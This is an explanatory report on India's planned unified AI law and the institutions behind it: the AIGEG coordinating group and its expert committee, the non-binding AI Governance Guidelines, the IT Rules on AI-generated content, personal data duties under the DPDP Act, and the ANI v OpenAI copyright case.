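# India's AI Governance and Economic Group and the Plan for a Unified AI Law

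## The April 2026 report of a planned AI law and its background

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) coordinates policy on artificial intelligence across India's ministries. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set it up on 13 April 2026, and eight days later the Indian press was reporting that it would seek a law for AI companies. India has no such law, and AI companies are instead subject to general statutes on online services, personal data, consumer protection and crime. MeitY's published policy that April was *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a set of non-binding principles and recommendations by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, who thought a separate AI law unnecessary for the time being. The government now wants one. As of 6 December 2026, it had published no bill, and a promised consultation paper was late.

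### What officials told the press

In *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, published by the news site Rediff on 29 April 2026, Aryan (2026) wrote that senior officials expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. The framework would cover developers of large and small language models and of chatbots, and would include broader rules on how such technology should function. It would apply to every such company that operates in India or offers its tools there, which on a plain reading includes a foreign firm with Indian users but no Indian office.

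A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, which lets it answer questions, translate and write computer code. "Large" and "small" refer to the size of the model. A chatbot is an application for conversing with such a model. Many companies sell chatbots that run on models they license from others, so the officials' description covers both firms that build models and firms that only package them.

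Aryan named none of the officials. One of them, "familiar with the discussions", said the framework would set clearer boundaries for AI products and create regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of products under relaxed or tailored rules. The article describes sandboxes as if they were limits on products, but they usually give companies more room. In the article's only direct quotation, the same official said that rules for internet companies exist, but that AI "presents a different set of challenges" and companies that develop or offer AI tools must be accountable and obey domestic law. Companies already have to obey domestic law, so the quotation gives little indication of what would change. The new elements were the idea of a single framework and the number of companies it would cover.

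The officials were describing what they expected AIGEG to do, and the group itself had not decided to seek a law. Other outlets soon presented the plan as more definite. Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), a digest for people studying for the civil service examination, says the government set up AIGEG to develop the framework. Angel One's *India Plans Legal Framework for AI Companies and Tech Oversight* (2026), a stockbroker's blog post, says the group is already "spearheading" the work, and EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* credits AIGEG with proposing it. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes a broad mandate, from policy coordination to a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, but does not list drafting legislation.

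These accounts add no second source. EnterpriseAM attributes the story to the newspaper Business Standard, "citing unnamed officials", and The Mainstream's *Govt moves toward legal framework for regulating AI companies and tech oversight* repeats the official's quotation word for word. Angel One published its post early in the afternoon of 21 April and Vision IAS filed its digest under the same date, so the Business Standard report was out by then and Rediff's 29 April version is a republication. The officials therefore spoke close to AIGEG's first week, when the group can hardly have done much work on a law.

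Around the same time, a MeitY official gave a more cautious account in a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted as *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*. The official said the government had not ruled out a separate legal framework but considered dedicated legislation unnecessary for now. The two accounts may reflect a disagreement among officials, or only a difference between a near-term position and a longer-term plan, and we can't tell which from anonymous briefings. The April report is worth taking seriously because S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said much the same thing under his own name in July.

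According to the report, officials also expected AIGEG to steer most public AI funding to a few uses, probably in health care, agriculture and education, that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. They expected it to organise retraining for people whose work AI displaces as well.

### Which legal instruments bind companies

A "legal framework" can take several forms in India, and a company has to obey only some of them.

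| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament, with the President's assent | Yes |
| Rules | The government, using a power in an Act | Yes, within the limits of that Act |
| Advisory | A ministry or regulator | Not by itself |
| Guidelines | A ministry, or a committee it appoints | Not unless an Act or rules make them compulsory |
| Office memorandum | A ministry, writing to other government offices | No; it directs officials |

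An Act is the strongest of these. Only Parliament can pass one at the national level, and any new offence or penalty must be based on one. An Act may still not take effect for years, because Parliament often leaves the details to rules. Parliament passed India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. More than two years later, the drafting committee for the AI guidelines still described it as awaiting its rules, and its duties take effect in phases up to May 2027.

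Rules are quicker to make because Parliament does not have to approve them. The government writes them, publishes them in the official gazette and lays them before Parliament, which can change or annul them. MeitY has done most of its AI regulation this way, by amending the 2021 rules (the IT Rules) under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on online services. But rules may not go beyond the Act they are made under. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government fact-checking unit mark online content about the government's business as false, partly because the amendment exceeded the IT Act.

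That limit matters for AI because most duties in the IT Rules fall on intermediaries, which under the IT Act are services that receive, store or transmit electronic records on someone else's behalf, from telecom operators and search engines to cyber cafes. An intermediary that meets those duties keeps its safe harbour, the protection from liability for users' content under section 79 of the Act. Losing that protection is the main risk a platform faces if it breaks the IT Rules. A company that trains a language model and sells access to it may not be an intermediary, and if so it would not be exposed to that risk. Rules under the present IT Act could hardly provide a framework for every AI company in India, so the government would need a new Act or substantial amendments to the present one.

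An advisory is a letter in which a ministry or regulator tells companies what it expects of them, often by reminding them of duties they already have. In March 2024, MeitY issued one telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, it replaced the letter with a version that dropped this requirement. The first letter's legal force was doubtful from the start, but companies still took notice because the ministry that sends the advisory also writes the rules.

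According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, MeitY's draft amendments of 30 March 2026 would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence. An intermediary that did not comply could lose its safe harbour. Each document would have to be in writing and specify its legal basis and the class of intermediaries it covers. MeitY issued a revised draft on 21 April. If the government adopts the change, much of what the table lists as non-binding would bind intermediaries, but not AI companies that aren't intermediaries.

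A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is legally binding. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, or IT Rules, are binding despite the word "guidelines" because the government made them under a power in the IT Act. The AI Governance Guidelines were not made under any such power, so they are not binding. Some sectoral regulators can issue binding directions because Parliament has given them that authority in other Acts. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), for example, can issue them to the banks it supervises, including on how they use AI.

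An office memorandum is an internal government document that ministries commonly use to set up committees. Such a committee can advise, coordinate and recommend, but it has no power over private companies unless an Act or set of rules gives it that power.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

The guidelines took about two years to produce. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group wrote a draft, which MeitY opened to public comment in January 2025. It received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed an eleven-member drafting committee, led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review them. The committee included officials from MeitY and the telecommunications department, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software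 industry think tank iSPIRT. MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025.

The committee began from seven principles, which it called sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a short rule or aphorism. It adapted them from a report on AI in finance that an RBI committee had published that August:

1. Trust is the Foundation: without trust, people and firms will not adopt AI widely.
2. People First: humans should, as far as possible, keep final control of AI systems.
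3. Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. Accountability: responsibility should follow the function a company performs, the risk of harm and the care it took.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where that is technically feasible.
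7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

Six of these would fit in almost any country's AI principles. The exception, Innovation over Restraint, ranks one goal above another. The phrase "all other things being equal" weakens the ranking, but the rest of the document also favours innovation. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. It preferred to start with voluntary commitments, some of which could become compulsory as the industry matured. When the guidelines came out, Krishnan told Aryan (2025) that "regulation is not the priority today", though the government would legislate if the need arose.

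The committee found that existing statutes could deal with many of the risks, so a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage". Someone who uses a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, recording or video) to impersonate another person can face action under the IT Act and the criminal code, and the DPDP Act governs the use of personal data to train a model without consent. The committee wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law and close them with targeted amendments. It thought the IT Act, which is more than twenty years old, should make clear how AI systems are classified and who is liable for them. It also suggested changing copyright law to allow large-scale training on protected works, with safeguards for their owners. Finally, it asked for a review of the law that bans prenatal sex determination to prevent sex-selective abortion, because AI models that read medical scans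 could reveal the sex of a foetus.

The finding was conditional on "the current assessment of risks", and the committee's action plan shows what it expected to happen if that assessment changed. The plan lists studying gaps in the law as a short-term task and amending existing laws as a medium-term one, and it puts new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities" last. It sets no dates for these stages. A government that moved to a new law within a year or two would be acting faster than the committee had in mind, but it would not be contradicting the committee.

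The committee proposed a small permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and including regulators such as the RBI. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation. The government's recently established AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators. MeitY eventually set up the coordinating group as AIGEG, with a minister as chair and no sectoral regulators as members.

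The guidelines already contained much of what officials told Business Standard in April. The committee had recommended regulatory sandboxes with some legal immunity for participating companies, provided they published what they had tested and what risks they had found. It had also suggested that the coordinating group's functions include making sure that firms are "held accountable for compliance with local laws", and the unnamed official said nearly the same thing five months later. However, the guidelines do not contain a binding framework that covers every AI company.

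In December 2025 the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), called the guidelines "principle-based and not prescriptive" but said they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems. Because the guidelines have no legal force, any restriction has to come from the laws that sectoral regulators enforce. If none of those laws covered a high-risk use, the government could only make recommendations.

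### Timeline, November 2025 to December 2026

- 5 November 2025: MeitY releases the AI Governance Guidelines.
- 20 February 2026: Amendments to the IT Rules take effect, with duties for platforms to label and restrict certain AI-generated content.
- 13 April 2026: MeitY constitutes AIGEG, a date that the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) confirms.
- 21 April 2026: By this date Business Standard has reported that officials expect AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework. Rediff republishes the report on 29 April.
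- 23 June 2026: Anshu (2026), writing in Business Standard's Hindi edition, reports that the government plans a risk framework and a new law for AI companies, and that a bill may reach Parliament within the year.
- 3 July 2026: Krishnan says the time has probably come "to look at a separate legislation", as reported in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).
- 8 October 2026: Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promises a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).
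- 6 December 2026: The paper is still not out. MeitY attributes the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

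## Setting up a body to coordinate ministries and regulators

MeitY set up AIGEG through a short office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). It names ten members by office and lists nine tasks. A deputy secretary signed it on 13 April with the IT minister's approval. It cites no Act of Parliament and provides for no budget, staff, deadlines, meeting schedule or duty to publish.

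### The members and their tasks

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, and MeitY's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice chair. Four members are secretaries, the most senior civil servants in their departments. They come from telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY. The other members are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank), and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. MeitY's secretary is also the convener, who normally calls meetings and prepares the agenda. MeitY therefore has three of the ten seats and runs the group from day to day.

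| Kind of task | What the memorandum asks of AIGEG |
|---|---|
| Coordination and strategy | Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators; oversee national AI initiatives; develop India's position on AI governance; promote responsible innovation and useful deployment |
| Company compliance | Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for their compliance with local laws |
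| Risks and legal gaps | Study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments |
| Jobs and deployment | Prepare a ten-year deployment roadmap with industry; sort AI uses by readiness; assess effects on the labour market and plan for them |

MeitY took the first six tasks almost word for word from the AI Governance Guidelines and added the three on jobs and deployment. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, a news agency report of 16 April, the official announcement credited both the guidelines and the government's annual Economic Survey.

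Only the compliance task and the legal-gaps task relate directly to a law for AI companies. The compliance task lets AIGEG issue guidelines, but the memorandum does not specify who should follow them. They could cover how regulators enforce existing law or how companies comply with it. In both cases, "local laws" means India's existing laws, so the guidelines could explain existing duties but could not create new ones.

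If the government adopts its draft amendments to the IT Rules, MeitY could take a text that AIGEG has agreed on and issue it under its own name, and intermediaries would have to follow it to keep their safe harbour. This is probably the quickest way for AIGEG's work to become binding, though only on intermediaries.

The legal-gaps task refers to "legal amendments", which suggests changes to existing Acts more than a new one, and AIGEG's tasks in the memorandum do not include drafting a bill. The unified framework that officials described in April therefore goes further than the memorandum. It does not contradict the memorandum, because a study of gaps could still show that amendments are not enough.

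### What AIGEG can and cannot order

The Indian government can set up a committee without an Act. A committee as senior as AIGEG can still ask ministries for information, commission studies, agree a common position before diplomats negotiate abroad, and recommend legislation. Its chair can then take the recommendation to the Cabinet.

AIGEG could not fine a company, because Article 300A of the Constitution allows the state to take property only by authority of law, and no law gives AIGEG the power to penalise anyone. For the same reason, it could not force a company to hand over test results or withdraw a model. If AIGEG concluded that a chatbot company had trained its model on personal data without consent, it could at most refer the case to the Data Protection Board. An official summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* from February 2026 describes the board as the statutory enforcement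 body for data protection. Parliament gave the board the power to impose penalties of up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion) for breaches of the DPDP Act, once the relevant duties are in force.

Companies would probably pay attention to AIGEG anyway. Its chair runs MeitY, the ministry that writes the IT Rules and can order websites and apps blocked under the IT Act, on grounds such as national security. But MeitY had those powers before AIGEG existed and does not need the group's agreement to use them.

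AIGEG could not bind the Reserve Bank of India either. The RBI's authority over banks comes from its own statutes, and AIGEG's role under the memorandum is only to "coordinate" policy across regulators. If the group decided that no bank should refuse a loan on the output of an AI model alone, the RBI could turn that into a direction to banks, adopt something weaker or do nothing. The central government can give the RBI directions in the public interest under the RBI Act, after consulting its governor, but that power belongs to the government, and governments have treated it as a last resort. AIGEG is more likely to influence the RBI informally, for example through the economic affairs secretary, who sits on AIGEG and usually on the RBI's central board too.

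AIGEG has little formal authority even over other ministries. The economic affairs secretary answers to the finance minister, not to Vaishnaw, and the memorandum records only Vaishnaw's approval. By contrast, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Constitution of an Empowered Technology Group* (2020) records that the Cabinet approved a group to coordinate national policy on buying and developing costly technologies. Cabinet approval would have committed the other ministries to AIGEG's arrangement in advance, though it would not have given AIGEG any power over companies.

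Committees without legal powers have helped to produce legislation in India before, though slowly. The Planning Commission's *Constitution of Group of experts to deliberate on Privacy issues* (2011) set up a group under a retired judge, A.P. Shah, to write a paper that would help in drafting a privacy bill. The group reported in 2012, but no privacy Act followed. MeitY's *Constitution of a Committee of Experts* (2017) set up another, under the former Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna, to identify data protection issues and recommend ways to deal with them. It delivered a draft bill in 2018, and Parliament passed the DPDP Act, a considerably different text, five years later. AIGEG has one advantage over both groups because its chair is the minister who would probably introduce an AI bill, but it also has eight tasks besides studying the law.

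### The expert committee

On the same day, MeitY created TPEC to advise AIGEG. Its memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), lists six members. MeitY's secretary is the chair. Two members are academics: Ravindran, who led the drafting of the AI Governance Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry bodies:

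- NASSCOM, the trade association for software and IT services companies;
- the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM founded to work on privacy and cybersecurity;
- MAIT, the association of IT hardware manufacturers.

All six of TPEC's tasks are advisory. It is to provide AIGEG with expertise, brief it on important AI policy matters, report on new AI capabilities, identify risks and regulatory gaps, follow policy in other countries and contribute to India's diplomacy on AI. According to the official announcement in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India’s AI Governance Architecture* (2026), AIGEG sets "the strategic direction" and TPEC provides guidance on the subject matter. TPEC cannot direct a ministry or a company, and its memorandum does not require it to publish its advice or consult the public.

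AIGEG and TPEC both have the job of finding regulatory gaps, so TPEC may well do the first round of that work. It is an odd choice. Its memorandum reserves no seat for a lawyer, whereas the committee that wrote the guidelines included one. Half of its members represent associations of companies that an AI law would regulate. These associations have knowledge AIGEG needs about how companies build and sell AI products, but they have less reason to look for gaps that leave their members free of obligations. TPEC has no consumer group, trade union or digital rights organisation to look for those gaps instead.

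S. Krishnan, as MeitY's secretary, chairs TPEC and is the convener of AIGEG, which TPEC advises. This should make it easy for advice to reach AIGEG, but it also gives one official a good deal of control over what TPEC discusses and what AIGEG hears about it.

### Who has no seat

Some ministries are surprisingly absent from AIGEG, given its tasks. Three of the nine tasks concern deployment and jobs, but neither the labour ministry nor the skills ministry is a member. The ministries for health, agriculture and education, the likely focus of AI funding, have no seats either. The law ministry, which drafts government bills, and the industry department responsible for copyright are also missing. That department's committee has been studying the use of protected works in AI training since April 2025.

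State governments have no representative, although policing, public health and agriculture are largely their responsibility. Sectoral regulators, companies, universities, unions and consumer groups have none either. The memorandum has no provision for inviting outsiders to meetings, but it does not bar the chair from inviting them.

The guidelines asked for a "small and effective decision-making body", and a committee that included every affected ministry might have thirty members and decide very little. Leaving some ministries out would matter less if AIGEG brought in the labour ministry on jobs and the law ministry on legislation.

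That April, a retired senior civil servant from Punjab criticised AIGEG more broadly in an opinion column for ThePrint, *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). The writer objected to the absence of the defence and education ministries and wanted permanent seats for industry and academia. The main complaint was that AIGEG lacks the authority to make a ministry change its training programmes, overrule a purchase that locks in automation at the expense of jobs, or set binding deadlines across the public sector. The column proposes a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister to set strategy and settle disputes between ministries, with an enlarged AIGEG to carry out its decisions.

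The column is right about the lack of authority, but its other points need some qualification. It describes AIGEG's convener as a joint secretary-level official, but the memorandum gives that role to MeitY's secretary, who is two grades higher. It also doesn't mention TPEC, where academics and industry do have permanent seats, though only as advisers. The National Security Council Secretariat deals with some of the issues that the defence ministry would.

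A council under the Prime Minister would also solve only part of the problem. The Prime Minister can settle a dispute between the IT and finance ministries, which Vaishnaw cannot do alone. But a council created by memorandum would have no more power to fine an AI company than AIGEG.

MeitY does not appear to have answered the column. On the website of IndiaAI, its national AI programme, the government argues that AIGEG will bring faster coordination and clearer decisions while regulators keep their "domain-specific roles". That does not explain how the group would deal with a ministry that refused to cooperate.

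### A coordinating group, a new regulator or the existing ones

According to a summary by Creative First, a website about the creative industries, the guidelines gave three reasons for closer coordination: AI affects many sectors, regulators have limited capacity, and India has no dedicated regulator for emerging technologies. The first is a good argument for a coordinating group, but the other two support creating a regulator at least as well as they support coordination.

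A coordinating group is quick and easy to set up. MeitY created one with a memorandum and could change it with another. Such a group also helps when a company answers to several regulators. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers, for example, may have to satisfy the RBI on banking, the Data Protection Board on personal data and MeitY on online content. If these bodies give conflicting instructions, someone has to bring them together. But a coordinating group can only help agencies use the powers they already have, so it cannot help when no agency has power over a company.

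A statutory AI regulator would be a permanent body with powers from Parliament. An Act could let it demand test results, inspect companies, hear complaints and impose fines. The Act could also separate enforcement from the promotion of AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* give MeitY the jobs of promoting AI adoption and providing regulatory guidance, and a ministry with both jobs may hesitate to act against a company it wants to see grow. A statutory regulator would not necessarily be independent, though, because the government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board and could keep the same control over an AI regulator.

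The main arguments against a new regulator are that it would take a long time to set up and would be hard to staff. The DPDP Act will have taken almost four years to come fully into force. An AI regulator would have to compete for engineers with companies that can pay far more. It would also have to agree with the RBI, which would know more about lending, on which of them supervises a bank's lending model.

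The third possibility is to leave everything to the existing regulators, which already have legal powers and know their industries. According to the official summary from February, the RBI, the securities regulator and the insurance regulator enforce rules on technology, cybersecurity and risk. This may be enough for an AI tool with one use, because a bad credit model is mainly a credit problem. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot that one company offers to patients, investors and schoolchildren. Each regulator might see only its own part of the product, and no regulator would cover some uses.

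The government has so far combined a coordinating group with the existing regulators, which is reasonable while companies have only their present legal duties. A unified legal framework would put duties on AI companies that no sectoral regulator supervises, and AIGEG could not enforce those duties in its present form. An Act could make MeitY, the Data Protection Board or a new regulator responsible for enforcement. That body would still have to coordinate with the RBI and the other regulators, so AIGEG might remain useful.

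### Meetings and outputs

As of 6 December 2026, almost eight months after the memorandum, there appears to be no public record of an AIGEG meeting. No minutes, guidelines, studies or parliamentary answers about its work have come to light, and nothing from TPEC seems to be public either. The guidelines' action plan called for a regulatory gap analysis and a circular explaining which existing rules apply to AI, but AIGEG does not appear to have published a version of either.

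The group may still have been active, since neither memorandum requires publication and committees of Indian officials often work in private. Krishnan and Vaishnaw, who made the main public statements about a new law in July and October, are both members. They may have discussed the plan in AIGEG first, or MeitY may be preparing it alone.

The European Union's AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, also mainly coordinates and advises, but it is more open than AIGEG. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) gives the date and place of the latest session, 18 November in Brussels, and names the Irish presidency of the EU Council as its chair. MeitY could publish the same details about AIGEG's meetings without disclosing confidential advice. Until it does, a citizen could ask for the meeting dates under India's Right to Information Act,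 though the Act exempts some records of discussions among ministers and secretaries.

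## Reviewing what existing law requires of AI companies

Because the laws are public, readers can work out roughly what a gap analysis would find even without one from AIGEG. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026), a compliance guide from November, concentrates on the two statutes in its title, but a company that looked only at those would miss duties under copyright law, consumer law and the rules of its own industry.

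| Law or document | Status on 6 December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| IT Rules on AI-generated content | Binding on intermediaries | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| IT Rules changes on ministry advisories and continuous labels | Draft | Published 30 March and 21 April 2026 |
| DPDP Act | Binding in stages | November 2025 to May 2027 |
| IT Act, section 43A, on data security | Binding | Until May 2027 |
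| Copyright Act, 1957 | Binding, with its effect on AI training under appeal | In force since 1958 |
| Compulsory licence for AI training | Draft | Published December 2025 |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Binding | In force since July 2020 |
| RBI rules on outsourcing and digital lending | Binding on lenders | In force before 2026 |
| RBI advisories on AI | Voluntary in form | June 2026 |
| RBI guidance on model risk | Draft | Earlier draft published August 2024 |
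| Securities regulator's rule on AI tools | Binding on the firms it regulates | In force since 2025 |
| Telecom regulator's AI guidelines | Draft | Published 30 October 2026 |
| AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary | Published November 2025 |

### AI-generated content under the IT Rules

The February 2026 amendments are the only binding national rules that MeitY has written specifically for AI. They added "synthetically generated information" to the IT Rules, as LatestLaws' *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* reports. The term covers audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they seem authentic, and that depict a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. This definition leaves out obvious cartoons, and the rules also exclude routine editing such as compressing a file or correcting its colours.

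The definition also excludes text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. This is a large omission for chatbot companies, whose main product is written answers. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament in August that the government was conscious of threats from synthetic "audio, video and text". But the labelling duties he then described, as reported in Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), do not apply to text.

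An intermediary that lets people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata that helps trace its origin. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. It must also use technical measures to block certain unlawful material, including child sexual abuse images, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask people who upload content whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the content accordingly.

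These duties apply if the company offering the tool is an intermediary. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) by the news agency ANI, the government told Parliament on 29 July that a chatbot's status depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs.

The amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. This limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not a computer generated it. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* also lists shorter deadlines for user complaints, including two hours instead of 24 for nudity and impersonation.

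A three-hour takedown deadline suits a chatbot less well than a video, which stays at one address until someone deletes it. A chatbot generates each answer anew, so there may be nothing to take down. The company would instead have to change the model or filter its output, and the rules include no guidance on how to do that in three hours.

Three hours also leaves platforms little time to question a notice. The government had introduced some safeguards shortly before, which Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* presents as a gain in transparency and accountability. Since 15 November 2025, only senior officials have been able to send these notices, and they must give the legal basis and identify the content, but the safeguards do not give platforms a hearing.

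At one point, the February amendments cited only the code of criminal procedure when they should also have cited the penal code. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published sixteen days after the amendments, added the missing reference.

### The drafts that followed

MeitY proposed two more changes in the spring. One, in the draft of 30 March, would make the ministry's advisories and guidelines binding on intermediaries. Until now, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it "without consequence".

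The present rule requires a label to be prominent, and the draft of 21 April would require it to stay visible for the whole length of the content. A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough, according to ThePrint. The ministry originally gave the public until mid-April (16 April, according to Khaitan & Co) to comment on the March draft, and later moved the deadline for the whole package to 7 May.

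Neither change appears to have become law by 6 December, so companies should treat both as drafts. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), from 22 August, cites an official who said the ministry might issue the rule on advisories separately, but no notification seems to have followed.

The rule on advisories would matter more to AI companies than the rule on labels. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, argued that a future advisory on AI models could become binding on intermediaries without going through Parliament. It also argued that the rule exceeds the ministry's powers under the IT Act. Human Rights Watch objects in *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) that platforms would have to obey a range of executive documents, whereas now they have to act only on a court order or government notification.

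SFLC.in has a reasonable case, given the Bombay High Court's ruling on the fact-checking amendment. MeitY would probably reply that each document would have to specify its legal basis, so an advisory could only spell out existing duties. It is hard to judge whether the ministry would keep to that limit. No existing duty obviously supported the permission requirement in its first AI advisory of March 2024.

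### Personal data in training sets and chat logs

Most of the DPDP Act does not apply yet. MeitY issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and set three stages:

- **November 2025:** the definitions and the provisions that create the Data Protection Board.
- **November 2026:** registration of consent managers, which are companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent.
- **May 2027:** the duties of companies, the rights of individuals and the penalties.

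In December 2026, an AI company therefore has no enforceable duty under the Act to get consent for its training data. From May 2027, it will need either consent or one of a few other grounds, such as a legal obligation. Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose.

This will be difficult for anyone who trains a model on web pages, because the developer has no contact with most of the people those pages mention. The Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. That would cover a public blog post about the writer's own illness but not a neighbour's post about it, and a program that collects billions of pages can't reliably tell the two apart. The Act also exempts research, if the researchers follow government standards and do not use the data to make decisions about particular people. Some developers will probably argue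 that training counts as research. The Delhi High Court has provisionally accepted a similar argument under copyright law, but that statute differs in wording and purpose.

It is also unclear whether a trained model contains personal data. If a person withdraws consent, the developer can delete their records from the training set. Removing what the finished model learned from those records is much harder, and no provision of the Act settles whether the duty to erase requires it.

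The law is clearer on chat logs. Someone who types her symptoms into a chatbot does so to get an answer, and the company may use the information for that purpose. Training the next model on the conversation is a separate purpose and would normally require separate consent. The 2025 rules also require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, so a chatbot company could not safely promise to erase conversations immediately. With some exemptions, it will need verifiable parental consent for users under 18 and may not monitor their behaviour.

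The Act will apply to foreign companies that process data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A chatbot company with Indian users would have the same duties whether its servers were in India or abroad.

Until May 2027, people have to rely on section 43A of the IT Act. It lets them claim compensation from a company if its negligent security for sensitive data, such as bank details, passwords and health records, causes them a loss. The section contains no general duty to get consent for AI training. Still, its repeal will take away this right to compensation, and fines under the DPDP Act go to the state rather than the person harmed.

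### ANI v OpenAI and the copyright proposal

ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 over the copying of its news reports to train the models behind ChatGPT, and over answers that, ANI said, reproduced those reports. It asked for an interim injunction, which would have stopped the use until the trial was over. Justice Amit Bansal held 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026), and refused the injunction on 24 July 2026. The ruling is provisional on every point. SCC Online's *Delhi HC’s Threefold Test for AI Training* explains the reasoning.

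OpenAI first argued that Indian copyright law could not apply because it trained its models on servers in the United States. The judge disagreed because the chain of events began with access to ANI's reports from India, and storage abroad was only the last step. If storage location alone decided the matter, any infringer could escape Indian law by moving its servers.

The judge then turned to the training itself. Storing a protected work electronically reproduces it, which normally requires the owner's permission. But section 52 of the Copyright Act permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". The judge held that a private company can engage in private use if it keeps the stored copies to itself, and that research now includes machine learning. He found nothing in the provision limiting it to non-commercial activity, whereas Parliament had written that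 limit into other parts of the Act.

To decide whether the dealing was fair, the judge considered whether OpenAI used the reports only for training, whether ChatGPT competed with ANI or harmed its business, and whether it served the public interest, and found against ANI on all three. ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, and the judge thought a chatbot served a different purpose from a news agency.

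ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers failed because ANI had not specifically complained in its written claim about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up material online when asked a question. ChatGPT had apparently used this technique to find ANI's sample articles. It could not have memorised them, because they dated from after OpenAI had finished training the model. The judge also compared the answers with the articles and found no substantial copying. Another publisher with better examples might do better on this point.

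Finally, he weighed the harm to each side. ANI had once offered OpenAI a licence for 7.5 million dollars, which suggested that money could compensate it if it won at trial. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's web crawler but had not. An injunction would have affected millions of Indian users.

Both sides have appealed. ANI argues that section 52 contains specific exceptions and does not permit commercial use on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The reading of "private or personal use" looks like the weakest part of the judgment, since ChatGPT is a commercial product with a huge public audience. But even if the appeal judges rejected that reading, they could still refuse an injunction because damages would be an adequate remedy.

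OpenAI won at this stage but wants to overturn the finding on foreign servers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the finding could expose AI firms worldwide to lawsuits from Indian publishers. If OpenAI succeeded, only developers that trained in India would need the fair dealing defence. That would be awkward for a government that wants companies to train models in India. The court listed the appeals for 5 December, and no outcome was public by the next day.

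The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, has proposed letting AI developers train on any protected work to which they have lawful access, in return for royalties. Under its December 2025 working paper, owners could not refuse, and developers would pay the royalties out of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money. Parliament would probably have to amend the Copyright Act to carry out the proposal.

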